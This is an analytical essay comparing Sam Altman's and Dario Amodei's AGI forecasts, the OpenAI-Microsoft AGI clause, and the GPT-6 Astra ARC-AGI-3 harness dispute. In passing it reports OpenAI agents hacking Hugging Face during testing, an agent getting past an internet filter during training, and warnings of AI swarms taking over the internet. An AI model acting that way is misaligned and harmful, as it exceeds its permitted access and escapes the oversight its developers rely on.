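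The Charter's sentence is a poor basis for a contract of that size. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a more exact definition the year before. According to documents that OpenAI gave investors, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, or about $100 billion. This threshold doesn't necessarily track intelligence, since a chatbot might meet it with enough advertising, and a machine that could do original physics would miss it if it ran at a loss. The definition does protect Microsoft's investment, because the company wouldn't lose the technology until a full return was in reach.

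Suspicion about the clause persisted. Windows Central mentioned claims that OpenAI had planned to declare AGI early by shipping an AI coding agent. Under new terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. The announcement did not name the panel's members or the test they would apply. If the panel confirmed AGI, the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive rights would end. Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless that access had already ended in 2030. It would keep its rights to the models and products through 2032, even after AGI, so a declaration could no longer cut Microsoft off altogether.

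The clause lasted another six months. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, and on 27 April they replaced the deal. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison took that phrase to mean that the clause had ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported its removal. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a person familiar with Microsoft's position said the company had given up exclusivity for certainty, "without the fear of them triggering the AGI clause".

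The Irish Times gave the Charter's sentence as the clause's definition of AGI and did not mention the $100 billion. The contract isn't public, so the evidence for the profit threshold is The Information's account of the investor documents.

Altman made his "whooshing by" remark while the October terms were in force. Under those terms, an expert panel's finding that OpenAI had reached AGI would have freed it from paying Microsoft a fifth of its revenue, which is a reason to read the remark warily. But it is weak evidence that he was trying to escape the payments, because a podcast comment had no effect under the contract, and someone preparing a case for the panel would be unlikely to call the term useless. Since April 2026, no payment to Microsoft has depended on AGI, though the term may still impress customers and investors.

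### Whether GPT-6 Astra counts

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed everyone to the "AGI era" (TNW, *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*). Much of the argument that followed was about one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. It puts an AI agent into unfamiliar games without instructions (Buntz 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The agent has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves.

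The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software between the model and the game, and it controls what the model can carry over from one move to the next. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent at a cost of $26,000 with the Standard harness, which lets a model keep notes of its own choosing. With the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, it scored 99.9 per cent for $19,000.

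Memory seems to account for most of the gap. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The most widely circulated comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the Standard harness. TNW admitted that it had also printed the comparison without that caveat.

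OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed about this over Sol. The Decoder reported that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI therefore reran the test with its own software, which kept the reasoning. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that it left out each company's special settings to make the comparisons fair. Both arguments are reasonable for different purposes. The 62.7 per cent figure is the right one for ranking Astra against other companies' models, but the adapter's score is more suitable for comparing Astra with people, because a person playing a game can remember what they were thinking one move ago.

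OpenAI's announcement included a tribute from Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who wrote that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". This claim covers only the benchmark, and the parity is in efficiency. On 96 per cent of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI had changed several of its own figures in the announcement after publication, so anyone quoting them should note which version they come from.

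Most of the leaders' definitions leave the question open. Nobody earns a living playing these games, so the score is at best indirect evidence on the Charter's test. The games also don't require a new scientific theory, as Hassabis would. They most closely match Sutskever's definition because the agent has to learn something new, though learning a short game is much easier than learning a profession. The score bears most directly on Legg's minimal AGI. Ordinary people can play these games, so a model that couldn't would fail his test. Astra's result removes that objection, but every other mental task an ordinary person can do still has to be checked.

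## Sam Altman's interviews

Altman often talks about the arrival of AI, but he has seldom given a year for AGI itself. Most of his dates are for something else, such as superintelligence or "quite capable systems", so the table gives the subject of each forecast as well as its wording.

| Interview | Wording | Subject | Implied arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ezra Klein, 2021 | "doesn't really matter if it's 10 or 30 or 100 years" | Machine "descendants" that spread through the universe | 2031, 2051 or 2121 |
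| Fridman, March 2023 | "it doesn't feel that close to me" | AGI | None |
| Fridman, March 2024 | "by the end of this decade and possibly somewhat sooner than that" | "Quite capable systems" | 2030 or a little earlier |
| Garry Tan, November 2024 | "the next three or six or nine or whatever" | Years of steady progress towards superintelligence | 2027, 2030 or 2033 |
| Garry Tan, June 2025 | "in 10 or 20 years, unless something goes hugely wrong" | "Unimaginable super intelligence" | 2035 to 2045 |
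| Press report, September 2025 | "by the end of this decade, by 2030" | "Extraordinarily capable models" | 2030 |
| Invest Like The Best, July 2026 | "very close" (from a Chinese report) | AGI | Soon, no year |
| Axios, September 2026 | "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" | OpenAI's next models | Soon, no year |

### From "10 or 30 or 100 years" to "very close"

In 2021 Klein, of the New York Times, asked whether intelligent systems would be colonising the universe in 30 years. Altman said that timelines were hard to predict but that it would happen someday. His answer allowed for anything between 10 and 100 years, so it is unlikely to be proved wrong. He was more exact in *Moore's Law for Everything*, the essay that had caught Klein's attention, where he predicted that within five years, that is, by 2026, programs would read legal documents and give medical advice. Chatbots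 were doing both long before then.

Fridman recorded his first interview with Altman in March 2023, six days after OpenAI launched GPT-4. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, Altman discussed the timing of AGI without forecasting it. He asked Fridman to imagine that the takeoff, the climb from the first AGI to something far more powerful, could start next year or in 20 years and last one year or ten. Both men thought an early start and a slow takeoff would be safest. Altman also thought language models were only part of the way to AGI and OpenAI was still missing some important ideas. He would believe an oracle who told him that GPT-10 had turned out to be an AGI after only small changes, but he wouldn't have expected it.

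A year later Fridman asked him directly when "we as humanity" would build AGI. Altman complained about the word, then said, "in the interest of not trying to dodge a question", that by the end of the decade there would be systems people would call remarkable, though they might by then be too used to such systems to be impressed. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman* shows that the episode opens with a montage of clips, in which this prediction comes just before his remark that the road to AGI will be a power struggle. Anyone who heard only the first half-minute would take it for an AGI forecast. Altman was more definite when Fridman asked follow-up questions. He said that AGI ought to make the global economy feel materially different, and that a system able to speed up scientific discovery significantly would be "a huge deal".

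Tan runs Y Combinator, the start-up incubator that Altman used to run. In November 2024 he asked Altman about his recent essay, which said superintelligence might be a few thousand days away. The episode description in Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* (2024) calls this a prediction, but in the conversation Altman called it "our hope, our guess, whatever". He said he could see the previous three years' rate of progress continuing for three, six or nine more, and estimated that nine years would be about 3,500 days, though it is nearer 3,300. He seems to have been working out what his phrase meant as he spoke.

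In June 2025 Altman spoke to Tan of "unimaginable" superintelligence in 10 or 20 years, which moves the earliest date from 2027 to 2035. He may not have changed his mind, because this is presumably a higher bar than the system "quite capable of doing a lot of things" that he described in 2024. The context is also uncertain. In The Singju Post's *The Future of OpenAI, ChatGPT's Origins, and Building AI Hardware* (2025), the remark comes before Tan welcomes him, in what looks like another trailer, and Altman may have been describing the vision that attracted OpenAI's first supporters.

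That September, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune that Altman had made his "boldest prediction yet" about when AI would surpass human intelligence. He gave the same date as in March 2024, 2030, which was now a little over four years away instead of nearly six. He did describe the AI he expected by then more strongly, as "extraordinarily capable" rather than "quite capable".

According to 龙, Altman said in July 2026 on Invest Like The Best, a podcast for investors, that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, OpenAI's model at the time, was near the threshold. He also admitted that he might be too confident about OpenAI's progress and its coming models. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) describes a preview of GPT-6 Astra at which he said he expected the model to be the first to invent things "in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing". Scientific discovery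 is the closest he comes to a consistent test. In 2023 he told Fridman that a system unable to add significantly to scientific knowledge was not a superintelligence, and in 2024 he gave discovery as his personal example of what would make an AGI impressive.

His dates for robots are easier to compare. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that robots that could do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. Thirteen months later, on Invest Like The Best, he said robots were two or three years from catching on the way ChatGPT did, which means 2028 or 2029. The two forecasts are compatible, because robots could exist for a year or two before becoming popular, but a listener who remembered only "robots in two years" would think he had made much the same forecast twice.

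### Did he forecast AGI for 2025?

Tan ended the November 2024 interview by asking what Altman was excited about in 2025 and what was to come. The next words are "AGI? Yeah. Excited for that." Altman then said he was expecting a child and was more excited about that than he had ever been about anything.

The Y Combinator transcript doesn't show who said "AGI", because software made it and didn't mark the speakers. A second version has the same question mark and doesn't name the speakers either. The next answer is "Probably a kid" in one version and "Growing a kid" in the other. If Tan suggested AGI, Altman only agreed that it was exciting.

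If Altman said it, the plainest reading is that he expected AGI in 2025, since Tan had asked what was to come that year. He had been bullish throughout the interview. He said that for the first time OpenAI knew what to do, and that things would go "a lot faster than people are appreciating right now". He described five levels of AI: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators, and systems that could do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI had reached the second level in 2024 with its o1 model, and he expected the third sooner than most people did.

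But earlier in the same conversation Altman had said that getting from there to AGI would "still take a huge amount of work", and that it would be hard and take a while. People don't usually say that about something they expect within thirteen months. He could also have been excited about AGI in 2025 without expecting it to arrive that year. After a few words he moved on to a subject he plainly cared about more, which suggests that the remark was a joke or a reflex.

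2025 doesn't belong in a list of Altman's forecasts, because the case against including it is stronger. The video should settle whose voice it is, but not how seriously he meant the remark. The end of 2025 wouldn't have settled whether he was right either, because by then he was suggesting that AGI might already have arrived and passed unnoticed. He could claim success on that loose definition, but not on the one he gave Fridman, which required the economy to feel different.

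### Fear, early release and rules

Altman told Fridman in 2023 that it would be "crazy not to be a little bit afraid" of AI. Fridman asked him about Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone. Altman said there was "some chance of that", and that people had to admit it or they wouldn't work hard enough on the problem. Fast takeoffs frightened him most. His nearer worries were disinformation and economic shocks, which wouldn't require a superintelligence.

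Altman favored releasing systems early. He thought researchers had to learn from use because predictions about AI, including which safety problems would be hard, had mostly turned out to be wrong. If a company releases each model while it is still fairly weak, the company's mistakes are small and it can correct them before the next release, so it has fewer problems to get right on the first attempt. Early release also gives the public time to adapt and governments time to pass laws. Altman acknowledged that many AI safety researchers thought the policy was really bad.

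OpenAI was also already doing this. It had just released GPT-4, and later that week it began connecting ChatGPT to outside services and the web. The argument may still be right, though it works best for mistakes that appear in public and do limited damage. But in the breach that dominated Altman's interviews in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing, according to Axios. The damage came before any release OpenAI could have learned from.

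In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he favoured creating an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable AI models. The same month he said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the EU's planned AI law. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. He seems to have wanted regulation in general more than the EU's specific proposal.

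By March 2024 Altman was proposing something vaguer than a licence. He told Fridman that no company should be making these decisions and that governments needed to put "rules of the road" in place. He knew people would accuse him of wanting rules that protected OpenAI from competitors, and said he was willing to be misunderstood. When Fridman asked about losing control of AGI itself, Altman said it was "not my top worry". He called it a theatrical risk, the kind that makes a good climax for a film, and thought some safety researchers had fixed on it at the expense of other dangers. But he also said the problem was very hard and that OpenAI had good people working on it. Two months later the company disbanded the team it had set up to control superintelligent AI. At the time of the interview, Altman was dealing with a new board, formed after the failed attempt to remove him, and a lawsuit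 from Musk. He told Fridman that the "arms race" between companies made him nervous.

When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he said that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be disastrous for the American lead in AI. OpenAI was then building data centres in Texas for Stargate, which it had announced as a $500 billion project. In a live interview with the economist Tyler Cowen in October, he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about it deliberately taking over, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). OpenAI was then announcing so many infrastructure deals that the host in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* joked that reading them out could fill his half-hour.

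Altman's interview on Relentless appeared on 26 July 2026. According to OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face attack, the company had concluded six days earlier that its own agents were probably responsible. According to 茄子, Altman named AI authoritarianism as the greatest current risk. He warned that it would end very badly if a small group of people or companies tried to control AI, and said that every time people had traded freedom for safety, they had ended up worse off in the long run. Nobody has published the recording date, so he may not have known about the agents' probable role when he said this.

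Altman sounded quite different on 2 September, when he told Axios that OpenAI would probably now be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety" and that it was "sailing in unknown waters". OpenAI began rolling out Astra the next day. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace the frontier, meaning to slow the development of the most capable models so that safety work could keep up. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), published that day, covered both the danger to humanity and the timing of OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. Three days later, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported his statement that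 safety, not business pressure, must decide how fast the company moves.

In 2023, Altman told Fridman that if rivals got ahead by taking shortcuts, OpenAI wouldn't follow them. When Alex Kantrowitz interviewed him in December 2025, Kantrowitz described OpenAI as being in a "Code Red" over Google's Gemini 3 (*Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, 2025). The Code Red doesn't prove that OpenAI took shortcuts, but it suggests the company worried about being overtaken.

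OpenAI acted on the new position. The Press Trust of India reported that in late September the company said it was pausing training and some other work on its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Those decisions were expensive for a company preparing to sell shares, which makes it harder to dismiss Altman's words as publicity. But the pause came after an agent got past an internet filter during training. So far, OpenAI's pace has depended on incidents at least as much as on progress in alignment.

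### The reasons he gives for changing his mind

Altman told Tan in 2024 that OpenAI had been "badly wrong" many times, and that his general method was to hold a conviction firmly until there was data and then accept what the data showed. Some of his changes of position follow that rule quite closely.

The clearest example is from the same interview. Altman had expected the step from agents to innovators, the fourth of his five levels, to require new ideas of at least medium size. Then a start-up at a Y Combinator event used o1 to redesign an aircraft wing section repeatedly, turning a shape that couldn't fly into one with competitive lift. He said that this and a few other demonstrations had convinced him that people could get a great deal of innovation out of existing models. A hackathon entry is weak evidence for a claim about machine scientists, but because Altman named it, listeners can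 judge it for themselves.

His account of OpenAI's difficult year is similar. In early 2025 the company feared that revenue wouldn't grow fast enough to pay for the computing power it was buying, so it expanded into consumer apps and media to keep the chips in use. Revenue then grew much faster than expected. He told Invest Like The Best that the old worry now sounded absurd and that the lack of focus was partly his fault.

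Altman told Axios that he wouldn't base the case for caution about the pace of AI development on the one incident at Hugging Face, though that was the obvious reason to give. He instead cited the speed of progress and said models were becoming superhuman at many things. These reasons are based on evidence, though much of it is inside OpenAI, and they shift attention from a failure to the technology's success. His position has changed less than it may seem, because he has wanted a slow takeoff since at least 2023. But he used to see releasing models as a way to make AI safe, and he now wants each release to wait until the safety work is done.

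Altman told Fridman in 2024 that loss of control wasn't his top worry, but that it had been at times and might be again.

Altman's change of position on licensing is the hardest to explain. At the 2025 hearing he said that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid of regulation going too far. He may well have been sincere, but nobody can check that. The United States was already competing with China when he proposed the licence in 2023, but by 2025 OpenAI had far more money at stake in building quickly. He also didn't explain why he moved from "three or six or nine" years to "10 or 20", though he may just have been speaking loosely.

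### Investors, programmers and everyone else

Two of the interviews from July 2026 came out within days of each other, which makes them the best pair for comparing what Altman told different audiences. He told investors that AGI was very close and that the current model was near the threshold. On Relentless, a show for founders, he said that the singularity had already begun and that it was a continuous exponential curve with no single turning point. Both versions are exciting, but only the first includes a threshold that OpenAI is about to cross, which makes it more useful to an investor deciding whether to buy now.

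The dangers Altman discussed also depended on the audience. When the host of Invest Like The Best asked about distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the output of a better one, Altman said it wasn't among his top ten worries. On Cheeky Pint, he and Stripe's Collison spent about seven minutes on sandboxing, which means keeping a model inside a closed test environment. The episode description calls sandboxing superhuman models an unsolved dilemma. He told Raj Shamani's general audience that AI could go "really wrong" in two ways. In the first, people hand the future to systems far more capable than they are, "and we can't get it back", as TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* quotes him. In the second, one person, company or country becomes far more powerful than the rest. He called both scenarios "cartoonish", according to NDTV.

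The interviews differ partly because the hosts chose different questions. Cleo Abram, who makes videos for a general audience, opened her August 2025 interview by promising not to ask about valuation or fundraising, in The Singju Post's *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next* (2025). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has its own podcast, and its chapter list for Altman's episode gives about three and a half minutes to AI safety and almost six to making money from AI. Timing also matters, because news of OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face breach came between the July interviews and the autumn ones.

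A better test is a question that several audiences put to him in the same year, such as whether OpenAI should dominate AI. He said no each time but gave different reasons. He told investors that OpenAI didn't want to swallow every start-up and would rather sell the intelligence that other companies build on. At a summit for technology ministers, he said on stage with the US commerce secretary that it would be bad for global stability if OpenAI took all the value. He told Shamani that a world with one overwhelming power would be unstable and that several competing labs would be better. When Shamani then asked what advantage OpenAI had over the other labs, Altman listed more users, the best technology from chips to models, and the best brand, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026).

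The three reasons are compatible, and Altman had told Fridman in 2023 that there would be many AGIs and that this was good. He has therefore held his view on competition longer than most of his views, and he expresses it both to people who would reward him for it and to people who wouldn't. He is much less consistent about how near AGI is. The Deep View's *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6* quotes him telling Kantrowitz in December 2025 that the term was "very under-defined". Seven months later he was telling investors that AGI was very close.

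## Dario Amodei's interviews

Amodei gives dates more readily than Altman does, and he usually attaches a probability or some other hedge. His earliest known forecast is second-hand. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan* repeats New York Times reporting that in 2007 he told a friend the Singularity, the moment when AI overtakes the human brain, would arrive by 2040. His other forecasts come from essays and recorded conversations, including the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public event in March 2025.

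| Occasion | Horizon or date | What would arrive | How sure he was | Implied arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remark to a friend, 2007 | by 2040 | The Singularity | Unknown | 2040 at the latest |
| Patel, August 2023 | two or three years | A model that passes for a well-educated person in an hour's talk | It "could happen" | 2025 or 2026 |
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | "as early as 2026" | Powerful AI | It might take much longer | 2026 at the earliest |
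| Fridman, November 2024 | 2026 or 2027 | Powerful AI | An extrapolation | 2026 or 2027 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, March 2025 | two, three or maybe four years | Models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields | 70 or 80% | 2027 to 2029 |
| Patel, February 2026 | one to three years | A "country of geniuses" | About 50% | 2027 to 2029 |
| Patel, February 2026 | ten years | A "country of geniuses" | 90% | 2036 |
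| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | six to twelve months | AI able to lead a swarm that takes over the internet | Possible, unless the industry slows down | March to September 2027 |

The forecasts of March 2025 and February 2026 cover the same years, but Amodei's confidence fell from 70 or 80 per cent to about even odds. He was more likely speaking loosely than becoming less sure. In *Dario Amodei*, Patel's episode of 13 February 2026, he also expressed "very high conviction" that the geniuses would arrive within a few years. His ten-year figure rose during the same conversation from 90 per cent to "99%, 95%", although he had just said that wars and other accidents might cap it at 95. A ten-point difference between two of his interviews therefore needn't mean anything.

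Patel had expected a system that met the 2023 forecast to take over much office work, but Amodei hadn't promised that. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that a model could sound like an educated person and still be unable to take over AI research or seriously change the economy. A laboratory that employs a thousand experts gains little from someone slightly better than average at everything, and companies take time to work out how to use a chatbot. But he also suspected that models would pass all of these thresholds within a few years, a prediction vague enough to encourage Patel's hopes.

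Amodei's newest long interview is a 70-minute conversation with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, which *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) dates to 17 June 2026. Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代* (2026), a Chinese text that appears to come from the same conversation, has him forecasting that AI may replace large numbers of entry-level office workers in one to five years. He had given Axios the same range in May 2025 for half of all such jobs. Alex Kantrowitz raised the Axios claim at the start of a July 2025 interview on the Big Technology Podcast, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). Like the imaginary Speaker B, Amodei kept the same range, which made his predicted date a year later.

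### From scaling to a date

Amodei noticed that scaling worked before he had an explanation for it. At Baidu, in his first job in AI, he tried the simplest experiments he could think of on a speech recognition system. He added layers, trained it for longer and gave it more data, and saw consistent patterns in the results. Later he saw the same patterns in game-playing and robotics. When Patel asked him in 2023 why scaling works, he said nobody really knew. His tentative explanation was that language contains a few very common patterns, such as nouns following verbs, and many rare and subtle ones, and that each large increase in scale captures more of the rare ones. This would explain why bigger models are better, but he admitted it didn't explain why the improvement is so smooth.

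In 2017, by his account, he set out the idea in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It held that clever techniques matter very little and that only about seven things do:

- the amount of computing power
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that keeps working as the model grows, such as predicting the next word or reaching a goal
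- two numerical matters, normalization and conditioning, that keep training stable

Amodei told Patel that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it. OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018, so he either has the year slightly wrong or was thinking of work that OpenAI had not yet published.

Amodei said in 2026 that he still held the hypothesis and had seen very little that conflicted with it. But the list is broad enough to fit most ways of training a model, so the hypothesis did not depend on which method worked. In 2023 he said that if next-word prediction stopped working, he would turn to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a goal. He expected that to be slower, because somebody has to design the reward. By 2026 companies were using both methods, and he reported that each tenfold increase in training time raised scores on mathematics contests by about the same amount.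 He made a more testable claim in 2023, when he said he would be very surprised if a much bigger model turned out no better than its predecessor, whatever architecture its makers tried.

Amodei gets from scaling to a date by extending a second trend, in which models had gone from the level of a good high school student to that of a university student and were reaching PhD level. In *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (Lex Fridman Podcast, November 2024), he said that continuing this trend led to Nobel-level AI in 2026 or 2027, though many things could derail it. This second trend is less reliable than the first because extending it means forecasting abilities. In 2023 he had told Patel that a model's average error in predicting text was sometimes predictable to several significant figures, while particular abilities were very hard to predict. He compared the average error to the climate and particular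 abilities to the weather on one day.

### Work that nobody can mark

Amodei's main technical doubt is about tasks whose results are hard to check, because reinforcement learning needs a score. A computer can test a program by running it, but it can't do the same for a novel, a plan for a mission to Mars, or the kind of discovery that led to CRISPR gene editing. He reached his ten-year estimate of 90 per cent by subtracting about 5 per cent for this doubt and another 5 for outside shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories.

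Patel objected that people improve at both checkable and uncheckable tasks, so treating the two separately suggested that the models weren't really generalising. Amodei replied that the models already carried over a good deal from checkable tasks to the others. He compared this to GPT-1, which learned mostly from fiction and didn't get much better at other text as it improved at fiction. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it for, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices with roughly the right price. He expects reinforcement learning to lead to similar generalisation as companies add more kinds of task.

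The precedent is encouraging, but next-word prediction can be scored against any written sentence, including those in novels, and nobody has a comparable supply of scores for scientific originality. The doubt matters for Amodei's forecast because his definition of powerful AI requires Nobel-level ability in biology and writing. Models that mastered only the checkable tasks could automate most programming and still not meet that definition.

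Patel also raised an objection that he loosely attributed to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The objection was that a machine that learned as people do wouldn't need specially built practice environments to learn Excel. Amodei agreed that there was a puzzle, since models are trained on trillions of words and people aren't. He guessed that it didn't matter, because a model starts from random numbers and its training has to do some of the work that evolution did for the human brain.

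### How he retells his record

In the 2026 interview, Patel reminded Amodei that Anthropic had predicted Nobel-level systems by late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei traced the description to *Machines of Loving Grace*. He first said he had written that "we might get" powerful AI, and a moment later said, "I said we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027." In the essay, he wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. The essay didn't mention 2027, which comes from his interview with Fridman a month after the essay.

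His retelling turns the earliest possible date into the expected one and omits the warning about a long delay. People who misremember their forecasts usually make them look better, but this version makes him look worse if powerful AI arrives in 2029. He immediately added that it was a hunch and that he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. The essay is still a better source for its forecast than his retelling.

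In the February interview, he told Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two, apart from the emphasis on code. In 2023 he was more critical of himself, saying he hadn't foreseen how far models could improve at language after GPT-3 and had been wrong about most things when he reasoned from theory. Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic'in CEO'su Amodei'den yapay zekanın gelişim hızına yönelik itiraf* reports that in September 2026 he told CBS News he didn't think he had fully grasped what such fast progress would be like. He may have been sincere each time, since a person can predict the pace of progress correctly and still be unprepared to live through it.

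Amodei's older remarks resurfaced during a dispute in November 2026, when he called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* compared this denial with his prediction in late 2024 that AI systems "will be the leaders" and order people around, and with a remark to the New York Times in February 2026 about turning safety-critical decisions over to AI. His denial didn't address either remark. He could make the 2024 prediction without welcoming the result. The February remark is harder to reconcile with the denial because he said "we really want to" turn such decisions over, though he was talking only about decisions on which lives depend.

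### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei made his best-known prediction at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025. He thought that AI would be writing 90 per cent of the code in three to six months (June to September 2025) and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (March 2026).

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that he had made this prediction "eight or nine months ago", but he had made it eleven months earlier. He may have been thinking of a later occasion when he repeated it, and most people misdate events by a few months. However, his dating would move the end of the six-month period to November or December 2025, giving the prediction up to three more months to come true.

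Amodei said his prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers, but in 2025 he had been talking about programming in general. Anthropic's published figures are also lower, or later, than his claim suggests. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post, the company said that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. (Merging code means accepting it into the shared version of a program.) According to The Straits Times, Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing said that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. That was a year after the latest date in Amodei's prediction.

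These figures don't necessarily contradict him, because lines written, code merged and contributions are different measures. Suppose that in one week Claude writes 9,000 lines and the engineers write 1,000, so Claude has written 90 per cent of the lines. If the engineers then keep all of their own lines but only half of Claude's, Claude's share of the merged code is 4,500 lines out of 5,500, or 82 per cent. A "contribution" might be a line or a whole batch of changes. "More than 80 per cent" could in principle mean 91 per cent, though a company with that figure would probably have reported it.

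| Reading of the prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of all code | September 2025 | Missed; Amodei himself claims only "some places" |
| AI writes 90% of the lines at Anthropic | September 2025 | He says it happened, but gives no month and no figure |
| Claude writes 90% of the code Anthropic merges | September 2025 | Probably missed: over 80% in May 2026 |
| AI writes essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed, though he had said "may" |

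Amodei was wrong about the date on the most natural reading of his prediction, and he can't be shown to be right on the narrower one. But the share of Anthropic's code that Claude wrote rose from almost nothing to over 80 per cent in about fifteen months, so he was probably closer to the truth than someone who dismissed the prediction as absurd in March 2025.

Amodei complains that people heard a forecast about code as a forecast about jobs. The transcript supports him. Right after the prediction, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that programmers would still have to decide what to build, design it and judge whether it was secure, and that AI would make them more productive for as long as this lasted. But he then said that AI would eventually take over those tasks too, in every industry, so listeners' worries about their jobs had some basis in what he said. His complaint also doesn't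 excuse the timing, because AI had not written the predicted share of lines of code by the date he gave.

Patel raised a better objection, which was that a compiler, the program that turns a programmer's text into machine instructions, already writes "all the lines of software". What matters is how much faster the work goes. Amodei put the gain at 15 to 20 per cent, up from perhaps 5 per cent six months earlier, and mentioned Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a fraction f of the work goes s times faster and the rest is unchanged, then:

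overall speed = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

If writing code takes up a fifth of the time on a job and Claude makes that part five times faster, the whole job goes about 1.19 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.04)). So a model can write nearly all the code and still speed up the company by less than a fifth. By June 2026, according to Huxiu, Amodei's estimate had risen to 20 to 30 per cent.

Outsiders can't check these estimates either. Patel cited a study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI tools but got about 20 per cent less done. Amodei answered that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself and saw the results in its model launches every few months. Frequent launches are some evidence of higher productivity, but the company was also hiring and buying computers, which could explain them too.

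### Misuse, loss of control and the odds

In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate committee that models might enable large-scale biological attacks in two or three years. He explained his reasoning on the Dwarkesh Podcast the following week. Anthropic had spent about six months with specialists going through the steps of such an attack. Some steps could be found on Google, but others were only in scattered textbooks or known only to people who had done the laboratory work. Models sometimes supplied those missing pieces and sometimes made them up, and he thought the errors kept people safe. He expected the errors to shrink, based on a comparison of older and newer models. He put the odds of the danger materializing at perhaps 50-50.

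In March 2025 Amodei said Anthropic's models were getting close to letting an unskilled person follow their instructions and do what then took a doctorate in virology. He thought they might get there that year. In May 2025 Anthropic applied safeguards for that risk to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule the danger out. In September 2026 the company said it had blocked people from using its models for research that could have led to biological weapons (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026). His timing looks about right, but it is hard to be more exact because he forecast a risk, and Anthropic was working to prevent the attacks that would have proved it.

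In 2023, Amodei gave no date for when humans might lose control of AI. He said that scale wouldn't necessarily produce good values, because training teaches a model facts about the world without settling what values it should have. He also said that no one knew what happened inside a model when its makers trained it to behave well. He admitted that a government determined to steal Claude 2's weights would succeed, although saying so could have put off business customers.

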